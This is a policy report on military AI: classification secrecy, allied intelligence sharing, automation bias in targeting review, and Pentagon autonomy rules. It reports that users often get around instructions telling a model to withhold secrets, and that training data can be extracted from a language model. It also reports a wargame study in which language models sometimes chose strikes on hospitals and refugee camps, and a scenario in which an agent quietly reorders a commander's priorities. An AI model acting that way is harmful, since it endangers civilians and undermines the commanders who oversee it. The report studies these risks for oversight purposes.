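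In some civil cases, British courts can go further than American ones in examining secret evidence. Since 2013, judges have been able to hear such evidence in a closed session without the claimant, whose interests are represented by a security-cleared lawyer. The claimant may never learn why the case failed, but the judge can at least weigh the evidence. British secrecy can also be more complete. From September 2023 to July 2025, a court order prevented the press from reporting that the Ministry of Defence had leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, or that the order existed. Ministers did not tell the Intelligence and Security Committee about the leak while the order was in force.

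### What NSPM-11's annex withholds

NSPM-11, Trump's directive on AI in national security, required a classified annex within 90 days of signing, by 3 September 2026. The White House text has one sentence on the annex, which says only that it will "address sensitive national security issues". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* notes that the annex's contents are not public. There seems to be no public confirmation that the White House finished it on time.

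The annex might contain things almost everyone would want kept secret, such as methods for stealing an adversary's models. It could also contain rules for American commanders, such as when they may skip a test or which kinds of surveillance the administration considers authorised. The public memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but readers can't know how officials interpret those words. Outsiders also can't judge whether the Pentagon is following the President's policy while part of it is hidden. The annex can't override a statute or the Constitution, but a secret interpretation may last a long time if nobody able to challenge it knows about it.

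Much of the reporting that Trump ordered stays within the executive branch. Agencies must submit standard methods for testing AI to White House officials and then publish them "where appropriate". The memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. Congress can ask for the annex but may have to wait for it. Trump signed a secret directive on cyber operations in 2018, and the White House did not let lawmakers see it until 2020, after they had written a demand for it into the defence act.

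### What an enemy could use

The case for secrecy is strong when disclosure would help an enemy defeat the system. If a commander on the hostile coast learned that Maven's models miss launchers under one type of net, he would buy that net. If he learned that analysts discard any sighting more than an hour old, he could move his launchers every 50 minutes. Publishing such details could lead to the deaths of the sailors the strikes are meant to protect.

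Error rates need more careful treatment. An overall figure, such as the share of last year's alerts that were false, would be of little use to an enemy deciding where to hide, but a breakdown by weather, camouflage and vehicle type could be very useful. Frequent publication is risky even for overall figures. If the model finds 80% of launchers in May, the enemy introduces a new decoy in June, and the published figure then falls to 60%, the enemy learns that the decoy works. An annual average published after a delay would reveal much less, and the breakdown could go to cleared staff in Congress and at GAO.

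An overall rate can mislead readers who don't know how the testers chose their images, which is a reason to publish the method as well. Maven's scores for recognising tanks, including its lower scores in snow, have been public since 2024. Nobody has shown that their release helped an enemy, although the Pentagon would have good reasons not to disclose it if it had.

The argument for secrecy applies to only some audit results. A flaw that lets outsiders alter targets on the map should stay secret until it is fixed. Empty posts, missed deadlines and a council without a charter give an enemy nothing to exploit. The 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, and tells them not to classify it when they have significant doubt about the need. Outsiders struggle to enforce these rules because they can't easily show that a document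 was classified for the wrong reason without reading it.

Most contract terms could also be public. Voters could learn what Maven costs, whether Palantir must report errors and who owns the data without learning where the system's servers are or how many targets it can process. In April 2026, GAO publicly discussed terms on data rights and testing in a review of 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon. Suppliers may fear that rivals will undercut a published price. That concern is commercial, not military, and could justify withholding a detailed price list, but it is a weak reason to hide the total price or a clause saying who pays when the software fails.

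Secrecy also creates military risks. If one command learns that a model confuses lorries with launchers and restricts the finding too tightly, another command may repeat the mistake. A classified warning is safer than a public one only if it reaches every user.

### Using AI to classify documents

The Pentagon accepts that it classifies too much. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of software that helps with classification, to start within six months. The Air Force developed the software, a set of AI tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), and the Air Force's civilian head will run the trial. In his memo, which DefenseScoop has seen, Feinberg blamed current procedures for incorrect markings, data trapped in separate systems and slow public release of information.

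If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for every original classification decision in the department. It is unclear how much the software would decide. A searchable register of human decisions would be a modest reform, but software that made the decisions itself would take over a job the executive order gives to designated officials. A court or an inspector general might then struggle to find anyone who could explain the damage a particular disclosure would cause.

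A good register could reduce over-classification. Staff may work from an outdated guide, or copy a Secret marking because they can't find the reason for it. Software could show them the current rule and mark only the paragraphs that need protection. It could also work through old files, including the backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages mentioned in the Air Force's notice. One person spending a minute on each page would need about 1,300 years of full-time work. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with wrong markings, and that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

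The same software could spread the excessive secrecy it is supposed to correct. If its developers train it on past decisions that were too often overcautious, it will reproduce that caution. The people who tune it may add to this, because officials can lose their careers for releasing a real secret but rarely face consequences for withholding a harmless document. An error in a single department-wide reference would also affect every document that depends on it, whereas an error in one office's guide now affects mainly that office's work.

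Wrongly clearing pages for release could be more dangerous than wrongly withholding them. If the software wrongly cleared 1% of the backlog, that would be 1.4 million pages. Wallin also warns that an adversary could work out a secret by combining pieces that are harmless on their own. The Mack Institute sees a similar problem with language models that answer questions using passages from many documents, because an answer may combine unclassified facts into something that should be secret. A program that checks one page at a time would miss these combinations.

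The Pentagon didn't immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use. Wallin questioned how short the trial seemed. A few months may be enough to compare the software's markings with those of trained staff on the same documents, and to count how often each is too strict or too lax. Leaks from combining documents could take much longer to appear, because they depend on everything else the Pentagon has released.

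## How secrecy rules limit what allies can share

A Dutch officer with her government's highest clearance can still have no right to see an American map. Besides a classification, which sets how secret it is, a piece of information has a releasability rule, which states which foreign governments may receive it. AI command systems make releasability harder to manage because they combine many sources into one product, and each source may have a different list of permitted countries.

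### How a report reaches an ally

Suppose an American analyst at Central Command writes a Secret report on the launcher under the camouflage net, and a Dutch frigate is within the launcher's range.

The analyst must first mark the report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets out the main markings in its *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016). "REL TO USA, NLD" means that the organization that produced the information has approved its release to the Netherlands. "NOFORN" means that it cannot be released to any foreigner. If a classified report has other handling restrictions and nobody has made a release decision, staff must treat it as NOFORN.

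Next, a person or a program checks whether the Netherlands is on the list. If it isn't, the analyst goes to a foreign disclosure officer. These officers can release some kinds of information themselves but need other organisations' approval for the rest, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure*.

The organisation that produced the information decides whether to share it. The Pentagon directive *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets five tests. Sharing must fit both American foreign policy and American military aims. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The United States must gain at least as much as the information is worth, and officials may share only what the purpose requires. Sharing with the frigate would probably pass, because the directive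 counts an ally's military strength as a possible benefit to the United States. But the United States might tell the Dutch where the launcher is without telling them which satellite found it.

ODNI also distinguishes disclosure (showing or telling a foreigner something) from release (giving them a copy to keep). An American officer might be allowed to show a Dutch liaison officer data on the launcher on a screen, but not to send it to the frigate. Dutch software then couldn't combine that data with other information.

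Once an official approves the release, staff have to move the report from an American network to a separate Dutch or NATO one. They either send it through a gateway that blocks files without the right label or carry it across on a disc.

Under originator control, the Dutch may pass on information from the report only with the consent of the body that produced it. If a Norwegian ship joins the frigate, the Dutch need written American permission before using the report to warn its crew. ODNI applies this rule to the material "in any form", which would seem to include a summary by a language model. Under the same rule, the United States needs written consent before it shares secrets that another government supplied.

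### Why combining sources shrinks the audience

Now suppose the headquarters has drone video of the launcher that it may release to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also has radar data that it may release to NATO's 32 members. If a product that combines the two inherits both limits, it can go only to countries in both groups:

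{US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand} ∩ {32 NATO members} = {US, UK, Canada}

Australia is allowed to see the video and the Netherlands is allowed to see the radar data, but neither is allowed to see the better product that combines them. If the headquarters adds an intercepted call restricted to Americans, no ally may see the product.

ODNI's rules can be stricter than this. When the paragraphs of a document have different release lists, the marking for the whole document keeps only the codes that appear on every list. The manual lets staff expand only three codes into their member countries, including the Five Eyes code but not NATO's. In one of the manual's examples, a document with a Five Eyes paragraph and a paragraph for ISAF, the former NATO-led force in Afghanistan, is marked NOFORN, although all five countries had troops in that force. Read literally, the rule would also keep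 the combined launcher product from Britain and Canada, unless the radar's owner had listed the countries one by one.

An officer can share part of a document by sending an ally only the paragraphs it may read, but can't divide a single map symbol that software has calculated from three sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lets a paragraph or graphic keep its list of approved recipient countries only if everything in it is releasable to the same countries.

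The more sources a product draws on, the less likely it is to be releasable to an ally. If each source has a 95% chance of being releasable to the Netherlands, independently of the others, a product made from five sources has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) and one made from 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). The real decline is probably less steep, because sources from the same agency tend to have similar markings, but Central Command's version of Maven has far more than 20 feeds.

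The rules loosen somewhat in war. Under the 1992 directive, when fighting has begun or is imminent, a combatant commander may share information up to Top Secret with a participating allied force if combined operations require it. The commander must report this, and a national disclosure committee can then limit further sharing. So Central Command could probably warn the frigate. But the directive doesn't authorise anyone to share the national intelligence agencies' material, or another government's secrets without its consent, so Central Command might still have to wait before sharing a product that includes a CIA report or a British intercept.

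### What the ways round cost

The simplest way to make a restricted product shareable is to leave out the restricted source. Removing the intercept allows the launcher product to go to Britain and Canada. Removing the radar data too allows it to go to all of the Five Eyes, but makes it less reliable. In the hypothetical coastal search described earlier, 48% of the camera's alerts were correct, compared with 89% of those that radar confirmed. American staff could withhold the radar data but use it to choose which camera alerts to send Australia, sending only those the radar had confirmed. But that selection would reveal some of what the radar detected, so a strict disclosure officer might refuse.

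Staff can also make the answer less precise. Giving the launcher's position to within 500 metres instead of 10 hides how good the sensor is, but it makes the area where the launcher might be 2,500 times larger. The frigate could still use that position to stay out of range, but it couldn't responsibly fire a missile into an area that size.

Another option is to keep separate versions of the map for American, Five Eyes and NATO users. Each group sees everything it is entitled to, but somebody has to keep the versions consistent. If the launcher moves and a review delays the NATO update by half an hour, American and Dutch officers may discuss two different positions while believing they are looking at the same map.

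Originators can avoid some of the delay by giving up their veto in advance. ODNI's RELIDO marking lets a senior disclosure official decide on sharing without consulting the originator. The official may be quicker, but is less likely than the originator to know that a harmless-looking detail could expose an informant.

### Raw data and Link 16

Link 16, the NATO data standard, avoids part of this problem by carrying friendly positions and confirmed tracks instead of raw sensor data. ECFR attributes this design to the limited computing power of the 1990s, when raw data would have overwhelmed the system. Tracks are also easier to release, because a track shows where an aircraft is, whereas raw radar data can show how faint an echo the radar can detect, which would help an enemy evade it.

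The cost is that some aircraft go unseen. Suppose an American, a British and a Dutch radar each pick up a faint echo, and such an echo is five times as likely to appear if an aircraft is there as if it isn't. Without any echoes, the odds of an aircraft are 1 to 9, or 10%. Each echo multiplies the odds by five:

- one echo: 5 to 9, or 36%
- two echoes: 25 to 9, or 74%
- three echoes: 125 to 9, or 93%

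If each radar reports only objects detected with at least 90% confidence, none reports anything. With the raw data from all three, the headquarters would exceed 90% confidence, but it would not if the Dutch withheld theirs. This assumes the radars make unrelated mistakes, but a flock of birds might fool all three.

Incompatible systems can also prevent governments from sharing raw data, even when they are willing to. ECFR gives the example of a French radar that may be unable to send its data to an Israeli command system because different manufacturers built them with proprietary software.

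### When a model produced the intelligence

An ally can't judge from a release list how far to trust what it receives. Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, raised this problem at a conference in Colorado in May 2026. Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, reports that he wanted to know whose model an ally should use and in what context, what data it was trained on, and what assumptions and confidence threshold were documented.

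A confidence threshold is the score above which the software reports a detection. If the Americans set it at 0.5 and the Dutch at 0.9, the same satellite image might show 40 launchers on one map and 12 on the other. Scores from different models may not be comparable either. Of the objects scored at 0.9, nine in ten might be launchers with one model and seven in ten with another. An ally also can't anticipate failures like Maven's in snow without knowing which images the model was trained on.

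Lynch proposes one common AI model and interface for national and commercial partners across NATO. That would make scores easier to compare, but it would also lead everyone to make the same mistakes. If the model misses launchers under one type of net, a second country running it on the same image will miss them too. Separate models with a common way of reporting their scores, training data and known failures might be safer, though they would be harder to manage.

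He also said that the 32 allies rely on exceptions and workarounds to share even commercial data, such as satellite images bought from companies. NATO has agreed hundreds of common standards for things like air defence and data formats, and Lynch wants it to be as thorough about AI.

### Whether permission is the main obstacle

Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's military transformation, told reporters on 25 November 2026 that the alliance already had the technology but lacked the ability to share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. NATO's digital chief, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, told a conference in Turkey that month that "the bottleneck is often not technology, but permission", according to an AFP report in The Times of Israel, *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate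 balance between armies and industry*.

They are probably right about much of the delay. US auditors heard the same complaint about classification rules, and the Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* argues that NATO has capable sensors but shares their data selectively, across fragmented national systems. But the French radar shows that some technical barriers remain. There also seem to be no public figures on how many information-sharing requests allies refuse or how long the rest take, so outsiders can't tell how much time NATO would save by changing only the rules.

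### Letting software decide what to share

Vandier thinks AI can also help with permission to share data. He says an ally would not have to hand over everything it holds, because AI could select what is useful, hide some of the data and send only what is needed (Digi24's *Un comandant avertizează că NATO poate pierde războiul privind inteligența artificială*).

Maven already has a feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. According to unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, it tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. A language model helps users search the policies. CSIS expects that automating even parts of the process could make sharing considerably faster, but gives no figures for time saved or errors.

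Software should be good at checking whether the Netherlands is on a release list. Judging whether the United States gains enough from a release is much harder to automate, and so is hiding a source. For example, a program might delete the words "intercepted call" from a report but leave in what a launcher crew said inside a tunnel at 4.10 a.m. An enemy who saw the report would have reason to search the tunnel for a microphone.

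Small error rates also matter because leaked secrets can't be taken back. Software that handled 10,000 reports a day and wrongly released one in 1,000 would leak ten secrets a day. A sensible limit would be to let the software send reports on its own only when their labels already name the recipient, and have a disclosure officer read anything it has rewritten. This would still reduce the officer's routine work.

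### Secrets in commercial clouds

Many AI systems need more computing power than a headquarters has, so armed forces turn to companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Google for it. Vandier said that storing secret information in a commercial cloud was a major problem.

Current NATO policy allows work marked NATO Restricted, the alliance's lowest level of classification, in commercial clouds, but not Secret work, Dylan Brown of NATO's technology agency said at an Amazon conference. He estimated that about 80% of the alliance's administrative and operational work is at the Restricted level (Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování*). That includes many everyday tasks, but a Secret report on a launcher, for example, would have to stay out of these clouds.

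The Atlantic Council favours shared cloud processing in which each ally keeps ownership of its data and controls who receives it. Encryption can prevent the cloud company from reading stored files if the government holds the keys. But software usually has to decrypt data before analysing it, so allies would also have to trust the machines doing the analysis and the people who run them.

Some Europeans want to share military data without American involvement. The European Defence Agency plans a secure space for exchanging it by 2030, though a participant said the project was still at the study stage, according to Philenews' *Euractiv*. The space could remove the United States from exchanges of purely European data, but countries would still need to ask France before passing a French secret to Poland.

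### Models that learn secrets

ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the American classification system, warned in March that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can develop guidance for it. One difficult case is a model trained on classified documents.

A language model can memorize some of the text it was trained on. In 2020 researchers recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early language model, including people's names and phone numbers. A military model could reveal an informant's name in the same way. It could also reveal a secret through a paraphrase or a correct guess, without repeating a document exactly.

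An AI model trained on classified documents doesn't store a release marking with each fact, so it can't reliably withhold the facts that a Dutch user, for example, may not see. Instructing the model to withhold secrets helps, but users often get around such instructions. The cautious approach is to restrict the whole model as tightly as the most restricted document in its training data. If that data included a single batch of US-only documents, no ally could use the model.

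Image-recognition models can also reveal secrets. If a model shared with an ally recognises a new missile from directly above, the ally might infer that an American satellite has photographed one. An enemy who obtained the model could test different camouflage nets until the model no longer detected a missile launcher beneath them.

A safer design keeps the secrets in a database and lets the model look them up when someone asks a question. The software can check the user's clearance and nationality before it fetches each document, so the model wouldn't have the forbidden documents while it writes the answer. It could still combine permitted facts into a secret. Governments could also train a separate model for each group of allies, though models trained on less data might be worse.

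No military is publicly known to have leaked secrets to an ally this way, but a government that discovered such a leak would have good reasons not to disclose it.

### Why states hold back

States withhold information mostly to protect its source. Suppose the United States intercepts enemy calls that reveal a hidden launcher, and warns a Dutch frigate. If the frigate suddenly turns away, the enemy may realise that someone is listening to its calls and change how it communicates. The United States would then lose a source that might have provided hundreds more warnings.

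Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Major General Rainer Beeck, a senior NATO cyber commander, told AFP that "the problem is the trust". Leaks can come from large allies as well as small ones. In 2023 prosecutors charged Jack Teixeira, a junior American airman, after secret documents about Ukraine and several allies appeared on the chat service Discord.

Allies may also withhold information because they disagree about when and how to use force. The Netherlands has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. Dutch officials who expected American forces to use these weapons against the launcher might hesitate to provide its coordinates for fear of sharing responsibility for civilian deaths. A state may also withhold information as leverage in negotiations, or stop sharing altogether, as the United States did for a time with Ukraine.

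These reasons can justify withholding a source, but the partner may then have to act on a conclusion it can't check. Years before the Minab strike, an American analyst had noted changes at the site. An ally that received only the coordinates and the word "barracks" would have had little chance of finding that note.

In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and the explosives inside set off a much larger blast that killed at least 70 civilians. An official Dutch inquiry concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on its allies' information.

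Hiding sources can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the Americans send a camera sighting to both NATO and the Dutch without saying where it came from, and the Dutch include it in their own report to NATO. NATO's software may count the two reports as independent, although both come from one camera. Officers might then trust the sighting as if a radar had confirmed it, even though the second report adds no evidence. The Americans could prevent this by attaching a code to each sighting that shows when two reports have the same origin, without revealing what the origin is.

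## When human approval adds little to the system's recommendation

An ally that receives a sighting without its source can do little to check it. An officer in an American headquarters can have much the same problem if software chose the evidence on her screen. She still signs the order and answers for it, but her approval adds little if she would have approved almost anything the system recommended.

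### How software shapes the choice

Suppose 40 reports mention a launcher under a camouflage net. The system shows the officer the five it scores as most relevant, leaving out a note in which an analyst wondered whether the launcher was a decoy. It then offers three ways to strike and ranks the rocket battery first. Watching the site for another night isn't an option on the list, because the software only matches weapons to targets. The next recommendation arrives 90 seconds later, and 60 more are waiting.

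The officer is free to look for more reports, reject all three of the software's options or let the queue grow, but each of these takes time, whereas accepting an option takes one click. Wood and colleagues point to research on framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. They also mention action bias, a preference for acting even when waiting would be better. An officer shown a list of three strikes may see waiting as a failure to decide.

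The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless either, because, as Richard and colleagues note, the rate rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. If 98 of 100 recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer approves only two fewer than a reviewer who approves them all without reading.

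They want commands to record which recommendations people reject and why. A headquarters could also plant recommendations it knows are wrong, much as airport security managers insert pictures of guns into X-ray images of luggage. It would then learn how many errors its reviewers catch, but the software would have to reliably remove the planted targets before anyone could fire at them.

### The time for each target

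Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, with ten reviewers on duty at every moment. This is an illustration and doesn't describe any real unit, though American forces reportedly struck about that many targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Between them, the reviewers have

10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes

or 14.4 minutes for each target. If two people must check every target, each has 7.2 minutes. Keeping ten people on duty takes 30 people on eight-hour shifts, and the sum leaves no time for meals, handovers or discussion.

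Fourteen minutes may be enough to review a tank in an empty field, but it isn't much for a building in a town, where the reviewer has to compare old and new images, find out who uses the building and estimate who might die next door. Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of them came within four hours, ten reviewers would have 4.8 minutes for each.

A second check helps less if both reviewers have to work faster. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and a reviewer with 14.4 minutes per target catches 60% of the errors. Then 20 wrong targets get through. If a reviewer with 7.2 minutes catches only 40%, two working independently miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so 18 wrong targets get through, only two fewer than with one reviewer. The pair could do worse than one unhurried reviewer if the second can see that the first has approved the target.

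In a hypothetical scenario from Richard and colleagues, each officer's workload depends on how fast the system produces recommendations, so officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is heaviest. A commander could prevent this by capping how many targets each reviewer handles per hour and letting the rest wait, but the army would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

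### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People accept a wrong recommendation, or they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied the first kind in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with more than 500 students and online volunteers. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their answer, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Participants had good reason to doubt themselves, since they had only glimpsed the images and couldn't look again. An analyst who can replay the video, and has time to, should be harder to sway.

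Research on serving personnel is scarcer and older. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) asked 42 members of the US Navy to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated in-flight missiles to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse. The experiment measured overload, not willingness to accept bad advice, but the two probably occur together in a busy targeting cell.

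In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation. More automation improved performance while the software worked, but left people less aware of what was happening and worse at coping when it failed. These harms were most likely when the software selected actions rather than only analysing information. On that evidence, software that ranks possible strikes carries more risk of automation bias than software that draws a yellow box around a vehicle.

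Explaining a recommendation or giving reviewers a little training doesn't always help. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes made people rely too much on software by making its answers seem more plausible. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a person or an AI. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers more trusting without teaching them where the software fails.

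There seems to be no public experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured how many planted errors serving targeting officers caught in realistic intelligence. But two accidents in 2003 suggest that soldiers can also trust software too much. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software.

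### What is known about Lavender

The best-known allegation that people approved targets with little checking concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. They also said the army knew from a manual check of several hundred cases that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

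If both figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked, and one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that a person was male would have caught few of the errors, because most men marked by mistake would pass. These numbers are only calculations from the allegations, since Israel did not strike everyone on the list.

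The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database and said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officers can use a database to produce a list of suspects, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long anyone spent on it.

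In December 2024 the *New York Times* supported part of Abraham's account, reporting that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, close to the limit his sources had described. This doesn't confirm the error rate or the 20-second reviews, and no independent audit of either seems to be public. Lavender is therefore better evidence of how human approval can become a formality than of how often that happened.

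### How language models choose targets in simulations

Lavender drew up a list of people, whereas a language model that proposes courses of action would influence what kinds of target an officer considers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models by letting them choose the actions themselves. Each model played 30 games of an invented air war lasting 14 turns, controlling all six countries. On each turn, it chose three actions for each country from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" infrastructure such as railway stations, which soldiers and civilians share.

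| Model | Games with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Only LLaMA and Gemini differed by a statistically reliable margin in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ reliably in their use of dual-use strikes, which can be lawful but require a judgement about harm to civilians.

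The first column makes the models' individual decisions look more reckless than they were. In each game, six countries choose three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Random choices would produce 42 civilian strikes per game, compared with 3.47 for the worst model. The models therefore mostly avoided civilian targets, but an armed force can't accept a planner that sometimes targets hospitals.

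The choices also became more harmful as the games went on. For strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, expected civilian casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed casualty value based on three past attacks, so these numbers are useful for comparing choices but don't predict real casualties.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the entries were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models were ordinary commercial versions, not military ones, and no people played the game for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 214 national security experts played through a fictional US-China crisis. The models in that study broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on individual actions. The models' choices barely changed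 when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

Neither study tests a model that proposes a strike to an officer who can refuse it. An attentive officer would presumably reject an attack on a refugee camp, but she might not notice if the options became slightly more harmful each day of a long campaign.

### Whether testing can justify trust in an AI agent

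If officers can't check everything, armies have to rely more on testing the system beforehand. To see whether that works for AI agents, Richard and colleagues collected 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. These concern whether testers can describe in advance what a system may do, whether it stays the same after the test, whether its parts behave the same way together as they do separately, and whether a person can supervise it. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

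Each step of an agent's plan depends on the one before, so small differences grow. Two staffs who give a planning agent the same problem may get different plans without either having made a mistake. An agent with a memory can also change without any new software. In one of the paper's scenarios, an officer coming on duty inherits a map that mixes sensor observations with the system's inferences from them, and she can't tell which is which. Nobody repeats the tests, because the version number hasn't changed.

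In another scenario, an agent reorders the commander's priorities. It may have responded to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted, and the new list looks the same in both cases. To find out which happened, the commander would have to examine the reasoning behind the list, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

Richard and colleagues conclude that tests can still support narrow claims, such as how a system performs on specified missions and how much its results vary between runs. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date. This is sensible, but their paper analyses documents and hypothetical scenarios, not a real command system's performance. They identify supervision as a problem but don't assess ways to test it, because that would require experiments on people. The narrow claims they support therefore can't establish that an officer would catch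 an agent's mistake.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on human judgement in the use of force is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander set must stop or request operator input. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must examine it again.

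Senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent, but the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover a program that only ranks targets, but it does cover many of the missiles that such a program might recommend. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator's selection is therefore the safeguard, but the directive doesn't address how the operator makes it. If an operator spends two seconds choosing a building from a list that software drew up, and the missile hits that building, the weapon has worked as intended.

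The phrase "appropriate levels" is also hard to apply. The US government has defended it as flexible, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action belong under the directive. The article gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, since the formation a person selected no longer exists. A similar uncertainty could arise if an agent updated a target list after a commander had approved it.

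Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that the debate should cover more than how autonomous a system is. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. These questions apply equally to weapons and to programs that recommend targets, so they are a better starting point for rules on command software than autonomy alone.

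### The revision and the Senate's proposal

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, which also limits suppliers' control over military AI, requires the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to warn against a rushed revision. He asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also feared that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

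There seems to be no public text of a revised directive. Nearly two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still cited the 2023 version. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but outsiders may not see the notice.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that was approved in April 2026 but not released to the public. The doctrine describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike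 targets autonomously. That can be true today even if the doctrine is right about the future. But monitoring is difficult for people, who tend to notice failures late and need time to understand what is happening before they can step in.

Congress may set its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act on 10 June that would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law. Covered systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not its use in choosing nuclear targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy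 and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in charge of lethal force.

The records would probably improve decision support more than another statement that humans are responsible. After a strike like the one on the school at Minab, investigators could use them to see which evidence the system used to select the target. They would still need to know what the reviewer saw and how long the reviewer looked at it. The register could also include errors that reviewers caught, which would show whether review works.

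Liang describes the framework as covering military AI as well as autonomous weapons, but how much decision support it covers would depend on the final definitions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, would do much of the testing. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang calls the Senate text's passage through Congress uncertain.

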